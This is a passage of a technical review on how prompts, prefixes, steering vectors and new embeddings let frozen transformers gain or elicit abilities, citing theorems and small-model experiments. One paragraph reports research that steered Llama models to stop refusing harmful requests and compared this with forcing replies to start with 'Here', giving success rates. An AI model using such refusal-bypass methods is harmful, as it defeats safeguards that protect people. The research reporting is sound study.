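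The transformer constructed in *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (Nakada, Ji and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to working like a computer's processor. It has seven layers and can run any neural network of a certain width if the prompt contains that network's weights. Each weight matrix is a sum of outer products ũuᵀ, and the prompt contains u and ũ for each one. Given an input z, the frozen transformer multiplies each ũ by the dot product u·z, adds up the results for the layer and applies ReLU. It writes the answer as a new token, which is the input to the simulated network's next layer. Running a deeper network therefore requires more generated tokens but no more transformer layers.

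The number of prompt vectors is twice the sum of the matrices' ranks. The XOR network from the previous section has a first matrix of rank 2 (counting its constant as an input) and a second of rank 1, so its prompt would have six vectors. The transformer would then compute XOR even if it had no XOR circuit before. Unlike a lookup table, a prompt that holds weights can give correct answers for inputs it doesn't list.

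Unlike a language model, this machine has weights that Nakada and colleagues chose to make it an interpreter, and its attention layers use ReLU instead of softmax. Without softmax, prompt vectors don't compete with the content for attention, and the mixture formula doesn't apply.

*Ask, and it shall be given* proves that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that a single finite-size transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. So the strong form of the argument against insertion does not hold for every frozen transformer. If the weights contain an interpreter, the prompt can supply a new operation as data for it to run.

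### Kernel regression in a random attention head

Those results depend on weights that someone designed. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) prove one for a single attention head with random, untrained weights. For almost every draw of the weights, any Hölder function (one whose output can't jump when the input changes slightly) has a soft prompt that makes the head approximate it.

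The prompt makes the head carry out kernel regression, a standard way to estimate an unknown value from known examples. The estimate for a new input x is a weighted average of the known answers y₁, …, yₙ. Example i has the weight exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/2h²), so nearby examples count most, and the bandwidth h sets how fast an example's influence fades with distance.

Attention is also a weighted average with exponential weights. The construction makes the two agree in four steps.

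1. Expand the exponent into x·xᵢ/h² − |xᵢ|²/2h² − |x|²/2h². The last part is the same for every example, so it cancels when the weights are divided by their total.
2. What remains is x multiplied by something, plus a constant. The score of a prompt vector pᵢ has the same form, because the query is a linear function of x and a constant.
3. Matching the two gives one equation for each coordinate of x and one for the constant. One more equation makes the value that the head reads from pᵢ equal to yᵢ.
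4. For an input with m coordinates, this makes m + 2 linear equations for pᵢ, which has as many entries as the network is wide. Random weights make the equations independent with probability 1, so a solution exists.

The head also attends to x itself, which would distort the average. Hsu and Lai therefore add a constant β to the score of every prompt vector, which shrinks the weight of x relative to the prompt by a factor of e^β. In the mixture formula, λ approaches 1, so the output is almost entirely the average c, with very little of the old output t. The average varies with x because x determines which prompt vectors receive the most attention. The construction relies on this variation, which the trained prefixes in Petrov and colleagues' study did not use.

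Three prompt vectors are enough to make the head approximate XOR. Let x be the number of the two inputs that are 1, and take the examples 0 → 0, 1 → 1 and 2 → 0 with h = 0.4. For the example 1 → 1, the right-hand sides of the three equations are 6.25, −3.125 + β and 1. With a large β, the head outputs about 0.04, 0.92 and 0.04 for x = 0, 1 and 2. A different prompt would make the same head compute a different function. But each prompt vector stores only one example, and the head only interpolates between examples.

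The method needs many prompt vectors when inputs have many dimensions. With n prompt vectors, the average squared error shrinks as n^(−2α/(2α + d)), apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the dimension of the surface on which the inputs lie and α, which is at most 1, measures smoothness. For α = 1 and d = 2, halving the error takes 4 times as many vectors. For d = 20, it takes about 2,000 times as many. Hsu and Lai's rate is close to the best that any method can guarantee from noisy examples, so this weakness is not specific to prompts.

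The vectors must also get longer, in proportion to n^(2/(2α + d)), because distinguishing more examples requires larger scores. Widening the network at first allows shorter vectors, but if the embedding is random too, the required length eventually rises again, roughly as the square root of the width. Length might be a hard obstacle in practice, because most language models rescale each vector to a standard size before a layer processes it. Hsu and Lai leave this rescaling, feed-forward layers and greater depth to future work.

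### Why the two sets of theorems are compatible

Hsu and Lai's input is a single token, so there is no attention among content tokens to rearrange. With two tokens, the restriction can make a task impossible. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) describes a one-layer transformer and two inputs, (x₁, x₀) and (x₂, x₀), that end in the same token. The transformer must produce a particular output at the last position for each input. For some pairs of target outputs, no prompt of any length produces both.

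The mixture formula shows why. The query comes from x₀ in both cases, so the prompt's average c is also the same. The old outputs t₁ and t₂ differ, and each new output lies on the straight line from its t to c. A prompt can therefore reach both targets only if the line from t₁ through the first target meets the line from t₂ through the second, and in a high-dimensional space two lines usually don't meet. More prompt vectors give a wider choice of c, but c must still lie on both lines.

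The proof assumes, among other things, a single attention head and a feed-forward layer that never maps different inputs to the same output. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa et al., 2025) drops most of the assumptions and extends the result to several heads, but still covers only one transformer layer. In a second layer, the vector at the last position would already carry information about x₁ or x₂, so the queries would differ and the two inputs would no longer share the same c.

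None of these theorems establishes which functions a given trained model with dozens of layers can compute when given the right prompt. The limits on attention hold for any weights but cover only one or two layers. The universality results cover designed weights, or random weights in a single head. Pretraining may well build something like an interpreter, since language models learn to follow instructions and examples in their prompts, but no theorem establishes how general it is.

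Even where a good prompt exists, training may fail to find it. Hsu and Lai tested this with noisy samples of a smooth function on a sphere. Their constructed prompts matched ordinary kernel regression almost exactly. When only the attention weights were random, prompts trained by gradient descent did slightly better than the constructed ones. When every weight was random, trained prompts learned nothing useful, although Hsu and Lai could construct a good prompt for the same network. They attribute the failure to the size of the random weights, which made the attention scores too extreme for gradient training. Training the weights without a prompt necessarily failed in both networks, because a head with one input token can only multiply by a matrix and add a constant.

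Universal approximation is also weaker than it sounds, because a large enough table of answers meets the definition. Petrov and colleagues' single vector is such a table, and Hsu and Lai's prompt is a smoothed one. Either could give a frozen model new facts. Nakada and colleagues' prompt gives it a new operation, but someone must first find the weights to put in the prompt.

### How much a prompt can hold

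Meyer and colleagues object that universality theorems rely on artificial weights and sometimes on absurd prompts. They calculate that a construction by Jerry Yao-Chieh Hu and co-authors would need a prompt with more than 10^(10^640) numbers to memorise two short input-output pairs. The limits that Meyer and colleagues derive apply to any transformer whose input vectors are bounded in size.

The main proof is a counting argument. A transformer with bounded inputs has a Lipschitz constant L, so a change in the prompt changes the output by at most L times as much. Prompts that are close enough together therefore produce practically the same output. This leaves a finite number of distinguishable prompts, which grows exponentially with prompt length, while the number of distinguishable sets of answers grows exponentially with the number of answers. Once there are more sets of answers than prompts,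 most sets are unreachable, and the reachable fraction shrinks exponentially with each additional answer.

The number of arbitrary answers a prompt can determine is therefore at most proportional to its length. For example, if L is 1,000 and the answers must be accurate to a thirtieth of the largest vector's size, each prompt vector can determine about five output vectors. This limit matters more for new facts than for a skill that follows a short rule. A similar counting argument applies to any bounded set of trained numbers, including a LoRA update, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer weights to prompts.

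Meyer and colleagues also prove that memory is capped no matter how long the prompt is. Attention takes averages, so the effect of a very long prompt depends on the proportion of each kind of vector in it, and limited precision allows only a finite number of different proportions. They present this as the first formal proof that models get worse at using information as the context grows, which users often see. But the cap is too high to explain much of that decline. It grows roughly as (2Lr)^d, where r is the largest allowed vector size and d is the number of entries per vector. With the 768 entries of the small model BERT, even 2Lr = 2 gives a number with more than 200 digits, so no real prompt comes near the cap.

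### Prompts made of ordinary text

A text prompt, or hard prompt, can use only vectors from the model's vocabulary. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that this restriction makes good prompts hard to find. Deciding whether a text prompt of reasonable length can reach a given level of performance is NP-complete, even for a task with a single question and answer, which means no known method solves every case efficiently.

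A prompt can be too short or too long to steer a frozen transformer well. If the prompt is much shorter than the required answer, its influence fades as the answer goes on, and the average error per token hardly changes. If the prompt is far longer than the question and answer together, the question's share of the attention becomes negligible, and the model gives nearly the same answer to all questions with the same length and last token. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least in some transformers. Yu and colleagues' theorems don't specify how long a prompt must be before the question's share becomes negligible in a particular model, so they are compatible with models that answer many different questions about a long document.

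Yu and colleagues also show that, for any model and any data, a prompt that works on a sample of examples will work about as well on new ones if the examples greatly outnumber the prompt's tokens. By their formula, a 20-token prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 needs about 176,000 examples to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that its success rate changes by at most 10 percentage points on new data. This is a worst-case figure, and ordinary prompts may need far fewer. But Yu and colleagues construct a transformer for which the worst case occurs. A prompt with about 0.4 tokens per example solves every example in the sample by retrieving a table, without teaching the model a rule, and scores at least 90 percentage points lower on new data.

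Steering vectors are not restricted to vocabulary vectors. As the previous section explained, Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered activation almost never coincides with one that a text prompt produces. The proof treats the distance between the two as a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero, so one example of a nonzero distance is enough to prove the result. The proof doesn't extend to soft prompts, which vary continuously. It also assumes unlimited numerical precision, though experiments on a model with weights rounded to 4 bits gave similar results.

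In their experiments, Mishra and colleagues tried to recover prompts from activations by testing every token at each position until one matched. This method recovered the original prompts from the natural activations of three small models. With steered activations, it failed at the first token every time. The nearest tokens were mostly those of the original prompt, so the steered state was a shifted version of the original state rather than the state for some other prompt.

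Such a state may still lead only to behavior that text can also produce. Mishra and colleagues steered models to stop refusing harmful requests and compared this with forcing the reply to begin with "Here". In Llama-3.2-1B, the share of requests that the model didn't refuse was 16 per cent normally, 96 per cent with "Here" and 98 per cent with steering, judged by matching phrases in the replies. In a version of Llama-3-8B with extra safety training, "Here" had no effect, while steering raised the share to 91 per cent. A different prompt might still have worked on that model.

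## Tests on small models whose training tasks are known

Researchers can't easily tell whether a large language model has learned anything new, because nobody knows everything in its training text. If a steering vector makes such a model sort a list backwards, its training text may already have included thousands of backward lists. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on a few tasks they choose. They then know which tasks are new to the model, although they still don't know which circuits it built during training.

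### Sorting, adding and counting

To test their analysis of prefixes, Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits from 0 to 7 into ascending order. It did so without a mistake 91 per cent of the time. They then tried to make it sort in descending order. A one-vector prefix scored 0 per cent, while full fine-tuning reached 85 per cent, though the fine-tuned model could no longer sort in ascending order at all.

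The attention patterns explain the difference. The trained head attended to the smallest digits first. Fine-tuning reversed this order, but with a prefix the head still attended to the zeros first, as the mixture formula from the previous section predicts. Sorting downwards was a new operation for this model because a prefix couldn't make its only head attend to the largest digits first, even though a person who can sort upwards can easily sort downwards.

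The next model had four heads and learned four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding 1 to every digit and adding 2. Each training example showed some digits followed by the solution to one task, without indicating which one, so the trained model guessed and scored about 25 per cent on each. A one-vector prefix for each task raised this to between 90 and 98 per cent. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the attention layer works on all four tasks at once and writes the solutions into different parts of the residual stream, and that the prefix then shifts the activations along a direction that determines which solution the feed-forward layer uses. Their measurements fit this account. Without a prefix, the activations after the last digit did not indicate which task the model was about to do, but with prefixes they fell into separate clusters. This is clearly elicitation, because the researchers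 had already trained the model on all four tasks.

A prefix could also combine abilities. Petrov and colleagues trained a 40-layer model on the same four tasks and gave it a prefix of twelve vectors. The prefix raised the model's accuracy from 0 to 93 per cent on a new task, sorting in ascending order and then adding 1. With a prefix, a model trained to add 1 could add 2 or 3.

Prefixes failed, however, at counting, which meant replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs (3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1). A transformer with two layers and two heads can do this exactly, but the 40-layer model scored only 1 per cent with its prefix. In a 4-layer model with the same training, a twelve-vector prefix scored 0 per cent while a rank-1 LoRA with the same number of trained parameters scored 92 per cent, so the number of parameters can't explain the failure.

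That LoRA changed only the feed-forward layers, so the query and key matrices stayed frozen, as they do with a prefix. Petrov and colleagues attribute the failures of prefixes mainly to their inability to create new attention patterns, but here new readers in the feed-forward layers were enough, presumably because they changed the vectors that later attention layers compare. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that new attention patterns require trained query and key matrices. Transformers whose query and key weights stayed frozen at random values learned to retrieve items from their input about as well as fully trained ones, while transformers with random attention scores that never vary with the input could not learn to do so.

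Petrov and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn new facts. They trained a 4-layer model to translate 4,921 English words into German, letter by letter, and then tried to make it translate the same words into Spanish. With a prefix of 66 vectors, the model got about ten words right, and these were words such as "solar" that are the same in English and Spanish. With a rank-4 LoRA, which had slightly fewer trained parameters, it learned 94.8 per cent of the words in half as many training steps. The experiment had no held-out words, so it tested only memory.

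*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports the same ranking in large language models, where prefix-tuning scored consistently below LoRA on three benchmarks when both methods added similar numbers of parameters.

### Whether a better prefix existed

Prefix training can fail because no prefix works or because training did not find one that does. For the one-layer sorting model, the mixture formula is a good reason to believe that none works. There is no such derivation for counting in deeper models, where the evidence is failed training runs. Petrov and colleagues tried prefixes of 10, 50 and 100 vectors in models with 4, 16 and 32 layers, and none learned counting.

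But some of their other runs failed when a good prefix almost certainly existed. In a single run on the 32-layer model, a 50-vector prefix didn't learn three of the four tasks the model had been trained on, although prefixes of 10 and 100 vectors did. In the 4-layer model, a 50-vector prefix was better at finding remainders than a 100-vector one. A longer prefix should be able to do nearly everything a shorter one can, because its extra vectors can be set to receive almost no attention. The likely cause in both cases is therefore how the prefix was trained.

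One test may show that prefixes can teach a little counting, though the models might have reached the same scores without it. The task was to keep the digits that occur at least N times, where N is the first digit, and to replace the others with 0. The 16-layer and 32-layer models reached about 50 per cent with 100 vectors. Petrov and colleagues found this surprising because the task is closely related to counting, and took it as a hint that recombining known skills may not fully explain what prefixes can learn. But if the digits are uniformly random, a model could score about 70 per cent by copying the input when N is 0 or 1 and answering with all zeros when N is 4 or more, because digits rarely occur that often in a sequence of ten.

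Searches for text prompts also miss good solutions, even in tiny models. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences of 0s and 1s and searched for prompts that would make the output follow a chosen pattern. The prompts were six symbols long, so they could check all 64. In the model where each symbol depended on the one before, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a standard search method, settled on prompts that ranked between 5th and 16th on average, depending on the pattern. Baker and colleagues' own method usually found one of the best three. With 50 symbols and the goal of making the model write balanced brackets, the model succeeded about 2 per cent of the time with prompts from their method and 61 per cent with prompts from the standard search.

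*Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss et al., 2025) reports that even exhaustive search doesn't reliably identify the best prompt for a trained network, and that examples of the target task can be surprisingly poor prompts. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a frozen model can't do something, though the evidence is stronger if a theory predicted the failure.

### Predicting coin flips

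In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) worked out in advance what prompts could achieve in a model that predicts coin flips. They trained two small networks, a one-layer transformer and an LSTM (an older design that reads one symbol at a time). Each training sequence came from a coin whose bias (probability of heads) was a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to estimate the bias from the flips so far.

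The best predictor for this training data starts with every bias equally likely and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. After k heads in n flips, it gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). Training pushes the network towards this predictor because any other makes larger errors on average.

A prompt made of flips changes the ideal predictor's beliefs in the same way as real flips. Genewein and colleagues conclude that good prompts exist if the target is a single task that could have occurred in training. For a coin with a bias of 0.2, a long prompt in which a fifth of the flips are heads leaves the predictor almost certain of the bias. A short prompt leaves it less certain. After one head and five tails, it predicts heads with probability 2/8 = 0.25, and the next few flips can still change that prediction a lot.

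In experiments by Genewein and colleagues, a soft prompt of six vectors made both networks predict this coin optimally, which no prompt of six ordinary flips could do. The vectors put the networks into states that no flips produce, yet the networks still predicted well. The prompt was trained on sequences of 50 flips, and the networks' predictions were only slightly worse at 200.

Their other target was a mixture of two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. Each sequence uses one of the two throughout, with equal chances. Heads are four times as likely from the 0.8 coin as from the 0.2 coin, and tails are four times as likely from the 0.2 coin. So if there have been D more heads than tails, the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin are 4ᴰ to 1. The ideal predictor for the mixture therefore responds to the same flips quite differently from the ideal predictor for the original training data:

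| Flips so far | Probability of heads, any bias possible | Probability of heads, two-coin mixture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 heads, 4 tails | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 10 heads | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 60 heads, 40 tails | 0.60 | 0.80 |

No prompt of ordinary flips can turn the first predictor into the second. After k heads in n flips, the probability density the first predictor assigns to a bias θ is proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which has a single peak at k/n. The second predictor's mixture has two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, with nothing in between. A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails puts the first predictor's peak at 0.5 and lowers the density at both 0.2 and 0.8.

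This proof doesn't cover soft prompts, which might push the network into a state with two peaks. In the experiments, soft prompts of either 6 or 25 vectors improved the predictions but did not make them optimal. Training all the weights did make them optimal, as did a rank-4 LoRA on the transformer's attention matrices. In the LSTM, two of the three ways of training only the input and output layers also worked.

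Both coins are familiar, since training covered every bias. In theory, a long enough prompt can make the ideal predictor expect either one, but no prompt can make it consider exactly those two. So the claim that insertion can only mix what a model already has overstates what insertion can do here, because some mixtures are also out of reach. A defender of that claim could reply that the mixture is a new operation, since it replaces the rule (k + 1)/(n + 2) with one based on 4ᴰ. The mixture is both a new combination of tasks and a new computation, so the four kinds of novelty can overlap.

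The limit also depends on what the model saw in training. If every training coin had a bias of either 1/3 or 2/3, a prompt with equally many heads and tails would leave both biases equally likely, so the predictor would still expect a mixture. Genewein and colleagues also consider an ideal predictor trained on everything a computer program could generate. The right prompt can bring it close to any computable pattern, including the two-coin mixture, but may have to be very long. Language models are trained on much broader data than coin predictors, so the two-coin failure doesn't directly apply to them. The Bayesian account may not fully apply either. Baker and colleagues, who extend it to sequences where each symbol depends on the one before, say real-world transformers fit it loosely at best.

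### Random transformers with trained inputs and outputs

Genewein and colleagues also trained soft prompts for an untrained transformer. Its weights were random and frozen, so anything it learned came from the inserted vectors. It came close to the ideal predictor both for coins of any bias and for the two-coin mixture, but its predictions quickly got worse beyond the 50 flips used in training. The same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM.

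Genewein and colleagues' transformer rescales its queries and keys to a standard size. This may have prevented the extreme attention scores that Hsu and Lai say made trained prompts fail in their fully random network.

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, gave random networks harder tasks and trained more than a prompt. They froze the layers of a two-layer transformer at their random starting values. They then trained the vectors for every token and every position, as well as the output layer. With a width of 1,024, the random transformer scored 100 per cent on four tasks:

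- adding two numbers modulo 199 (keeping only the remainder after division by 199)
- finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in the input
- adding two ten-digit numbers
- deciding whether a string of brackets balances

The model for ten-digit addition had about 104,000 trained parameters and 25 million frozen ones. A fully trained LSTM of the same width got only 53 per cent of these sums right.

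The output layer is a reader, so these results mix insertion with reader training. Zhong and Andreas separated the two by training each part alone:

| Task | Input vectors only | Output layer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Finding a value | 100% | 17.7% | 100% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 27.3% | 100% |
| Balanced brackets | 100% | 92.3% | 100% |

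They conclude that the input vectors and the output layer generally both need training, since training either alone doesn't solve all four tasks. But training only the input vectors was enough on three of the four, even though the network then had no trained reader. Training only the output layer did much worse. On finding a value and on ten-digit addition, it did about as well as a transformer in which a plain sum replaces attention (17.7 and 26.4 per cent). That simplified transformer scored 97.3 per cent on brackets, so the bracket task is a weak test.

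Modular addition does seem to need the trained reader. When only the input vectors were trained, the network got 68 per cent of its training sums right but almost none of the new ones, so it had memorised answers without learning to add. The output layer may matter more here because the answer is one of 199 numbers, usually not in the input, and a frozen output layer assigns each number a random direction. In the other three tasks, the answer is either already in the input or one of a few symbols.

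Training all the input vectors is a much less restricted form of insertion than adding a prefix or a single new word. It changes every token's vector, so it can alter how content tokens attend to one another even in the first layer, and the mixture formula doesn't limit it. In effect, it re-encodes the whole input in a form that suits the frozen network.

The random transformers that succeeded used recognisable methods. To find a value, they used a head in the first layer that made each value attend to its marker and a head in the second layer that used this to pick out the right value, much as fully trained transformers do. But random transformers had to be wide. At a width of 16, they scored 1.3 per cent on modular addition, against 97.2 per cent for fully trained ones. Like the XOR network with the dormant unit r, a wide random network can contain a useful circuit that nobody trained,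 and the right inputs can activate it.

*Skill Neologisms* (2026), a paper on learned tokens for skills, interprets the results of Petrov and colleagues and of Genewein and colleagues to mean, informally, that prompt tuning works only if the task is similar enough to pretraining that the weights contain the necessary circuits. The random transformers had no pretraining, yet their weights contained circuits for all four tasks, so a model can have the necessary circuits without having been pretrained on similar tasks.

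Zhong and Andreas generated small random transformers and trained the input and output layers of a larger random transformer to imitate them. The error rose sharply as the width of the small transformers grew from 12 to 16 to 32. They infer that random layers can perform only computations that fit into a few dimensions.

Random layers were also bad at storing facts. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random answer to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers and trained transformers of width 128 to memorise them. A fully trained transformer learned 80.5 per cent of the answers. A transformer with random layers learned only 4.5 per cent, even with its input vectors and output layer trained. The random transformer had fewer trainable parameters, but it also stored less in each one, 0.41 bits against 2.88. Results were mixed on language, which needs both facts and rules. After training on simple children's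 stories, a random transformer with about 10 million trainable parameters wrote mostly grammatical nonsense. It predicted text about as well as a fully trained model with 0.7 million trainable parameters.

Pretrained layers can be much more useful than random ones. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compares six frozen layers from Google's Gemma 4 31B with six frozen random layers of the same width. On Rule 90, a task in which each new bit is the XOR of two neighbouring bits, the random layers did no better than guessing during 50,000 training steps. Their final errors in two runs were 0.47 and 0.49, compared with 0.25 for the Gemma layers. The random layers partly learned copying and addition, but still had larger errors than the Gemma layers, such as 0.38 compared with 0.21 on addition.

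## New languages and images read by a frozen language model

Researchers have tested how far pretrained layers can be reused by giving frozen language models photographs, recorded speech or a language absent from their training data. In each case, newly trained weights turn the input into vectors, which the existing layers process as they would process words.

### An English model that reads other languages

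In *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019) started with BERT, a transformer that learns mainly by filling in blanked-out words. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the model on English Wikipedia.
2. Freeze its layers and train a new embedding table for a second language, using that language's Wikipedia and the same training task.
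3. Return to the English embeddings, freeze them, and fine-tune the layers on labelled English examples of some other task.
4. Swap in the second language's embeddings and test the model on that task in the second language.

The method uses no translations, and the layers never process the second language while their own weights are changing. (BERT's embedding table doubles as its output layer, so step 2 also trains a reader, but the tests below don't use it.)

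One test, XNLI, asks whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other, XQuAD, asks for the passage in a paragraph that answers a question, and the F1 score measures how well the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. Artetxe and colleagues compared their method with models of the same design that learned several languages together from the start. These are averages over 15 languages for XNLI and 11 for XQuAD:

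| Model | XNLI accuracy | XQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped embeddings only | 67.8 | 61.1 |
| With new position vectors, and noise during fine-tuning | 70.0 | 57.8 |
| With adapters as well | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| Trained on English and one other language together | 71.1 | 67.0 |
| Trained on 15 languages together | 70.5 | 65.7 |

Position vectors encode each token's place in the sequence, so a separate set for the second language allows for a different word order. The noise makes the layers more robust to embeddings they weren't trained on.

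The adapters, which train alongside the embeddings in step 2, are new readers for the second language. They raised the XQuAD average by 9 points, but most of that gain probably came from Turkish and Hindi, where the version without adapters had failed almost completely (17.5 and 21.5). That version already averaged 66.3 in the other nine languages. On XNLI, the adapters slightly lowered the average. So the English layers needed few new readers to handle these tasks in other languages.

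Aligning two languages' word vectors worked much less well. Artetxe and colleagues also trained word vectors for each language separately, mapped them into a shared space and then trained an English BERT on top, which scored about 40 on XQuAD. Unlike this mapping, training the new embeddings through the frozen layers adjusts them to the inputs those layers can already process.

### A multilingual model whose new embeddings failed

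Downey, Blevins and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Structure Matters*, got a contrary result with XLM-R, a multilingual model. They replaced its large embedding table with a smaller one for a single language and continued pretraining on text in that language, training either only the embeddings or all the weights. They then fine-tuned each version on labelled examples. When the new embeddings started at random values and the layers stayed frozen during the continued pretraining, the model labelled 59.2 per cent of words with the right part of speech, compared with 86.4 per cent for the original XLM-R fine-tuned on the same examples.

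The starting values turned out to matter a great deal:

| Starting values of the new embeddings | Only embeddings trained | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.2 | 72.4 |
| Based on writing system, position in the word and identical tokens | 82.5 | 91.3 |
| FOCUS, which averages the vectors of similar tokens | 84.8 | 91.7 |

Downey and colleagues attribute the failure partly to how XLM-R's embeddings are arranged. The embeddings cluster by writing system, and within each cluster, tokens that begin a word are separated from tokens that continue one. Random vectors all come from one distribution, so they fall outside the regions that the frozen layers learned to process for each script.

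The table fits this explanation, since a better start recovered most of the loss with the layers still frozen. Freezing can't be the whole cause, because a random start also did badly when all the weights were trainable. Training length may matter too, since Downey and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps, while Artetxe and colleagues trained for 250,000 on each new language.

Even with good starting values for the embeddings, training all the weights was better on average than training only the embeddings, though the advantage depended heavily on the language. With FOCUS, the two approaches differed by only 0.1 points in Russian and 0.3 in Hebrew, both of which XLM-R had learned from plenty of text. In Erzya, a Uralic language missing from its pretraining data, the model scored 48.6 with frozen layers and 76.1 when all the weights were trained. In North Sami, the scores were 73.6 and 92.1.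 The fully trained Erzya model did better with the same small amount of text. A model seems to need few new readers to use new vectors for words of a familiar language, but it may need many for an unfamiliar language, at least when text is scarce.

More recent work shows how closely the embeddings of separate models correspond. In *Are All Models Multimodal?*, Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) replaced about a third of Gemma 3's input vectors with vectors from Qwen3, a model from another company. They replaced the vectors for tokens that both models share, which make up at least 79 per cent of the text in the tests. To convert the vectors, they fitted one matrix to most of the shared tokens and rescaled the results to the usual length of Gemma's vectors, with no further training. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing scores 50 per cent, the frozen model scored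 77.5 per cent, compared with 78.7 per cent with its own vectors.

A map that could only rotate the vectors found the right token about as often, for 97.6 per cent of tokens it was not fitted on, but with it the model scored 53.9 on PIQA. So frozen layers may not process a vector properly even when it lands nearest to the right word. All of these tokens were already in Gemma's vocabulary, so the experiment tested compatibility and did not teach the model new ones.

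### Images in place of words

In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021), Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues used an image encoder to turn each image into two vectors, which they placed before the text. The vectors work like a soft prompt, except that they change with every image. The researchers trained the encoder from scratch on about three million captioned images by passing error signals back through a frozen language model, which had 7 billion parameters and had been trained only on text.

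After training only on captions, the system correctly answered 38.2 per cent of questions about images when given four worked examples in the prompt. A version in which the language model's weights also changed got 29.2 per cent. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues attribute the lower score to the small number of captions compared with the text used in pretraining. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) also reports that frozen models generalise better to new tasks.

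However, a version that received only black images during training got 33.3 per cent right, because many questions have a likely answer that doesn't depend on the picture. Real images added about 5 points.

An image could also bring out facts that the model had learned from text. When the system was shown an aeroplane and asked who invented it, it named the Wright brothers. It can't have learned this from the captions, because the dataset's makers had replaced proper names with general words such as "person". On questions that require outside knowledge, the system scored 12.6 per cent, and a version with a 400-million-parameter language model scored 6.6 per cent.

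Learning new names from the prompt went less well. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues showed the system a few images labelled with invented words, such as "dax" and "blicket", and asked it to name another image. With two words to choose from, it was right at most 58.9 per cent of the time, a little better than guessing. With five, it scored between 18 and 22 per cent, where guessing gives 20. With the real names, the five-way score reached about 34 per cent. The categories may well have been familiar from the captions, so even attaching a new name to a known thing was hard in a single pass through a frozen model.

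In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) froze the image encoder as well and trained only one linear layer between it and GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters. They compared three encoders: CLIP, trained on images with written descriptions; NF-ResNet, trained on images sorted into named categories; and BEIT, trained on images alone.

When the system captioned photographs of animals, it named the right animal 59 per cent of the time with CLIP, 43 per cent with NF-ResNet, 13 per cent with BEIT and 0.4 per cent with an untrained encoder. With each of the three trained encoders, the animal that the system most often named by mistake shared a similar proportion of the real animal's listed traits, such as stripes or claws, averaging 59 to 68 per cent. BEIT's vectors therefore gave the language model information about the general kind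 of animal, but often not enough to identify it.

That limit came from BEIT, not the frozen language model. After BEIT was trained further to sort images into categories, its captions scored 45.3 on one benchmark, up from 18.9 and slightly above CLIP's 43.9, with GPT-J still frozen. Merullo and colleagues also tested a version with CLIP in which they trained the encoder and added adapters to GPT-J. It scored lower on that benchmark, at 38.7, and was only about one point better at answering visual questions with four examples. New readers inside the language model added little to what the linear layer already provided.

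### Where image vectors turn into language

Schwettmann and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, found that the linear layer does not translate images into something like words for the frozen model to read as usual. In the combination they studied, BEIT and GPT-J, neither network had learned from images and text together, and the linear layer's outputs did not correspond to words that described the image.

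The translation happened deeper in GPT-J, in individual feed-forward units. One unit in layer 14 detects horses. Another, in layer 12, responds most to parts of images that contain water and makes words such as "swim" and "fishes" more likely. Schwettmann and colleagues found that such units have a systematic causal effect on the captions. Since GPT-J's weights never changed, the units' keys and values came entirely from text, and training the linear layer produced vectors that activate them.

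In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) looked for this translation across a whole model. They connected CLIP to a frozen Gemma 2 model through a linear layer and analysed the activations with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a few features, each with a short description. The autoencoders had learned these features only from text. In the early layers, the text features reconstructed the image activations badly. Around layer 18 of 26, the errors fell, and the strongest features began to match what was in the picture.

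Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, saw late translation in Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1 8B, where image activations did not come to resemble text activations even in later layers. They then trained the linear layer with an added penalty for image activations that the text features could not reconstruct. This produced a match from the early layers onward in every model they tested, and the share of strong features that fitted the image roughly tripled. They could then change what the model reported by editing text features at one place in the image, for example turning "a running dog" into "a running cat".

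So most of what an image contributes can be a combination of features the model learned from text. It is less clear that this is necessary, because the ordinary Llama system took in images without closely matching those features, though the autoencoders may have missed some of what Llama's layers use. The penalty improved Llama's scores on most benchmarks but slightly lowered the smallest Gemma model's.

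### Speech vectors that resemble no word

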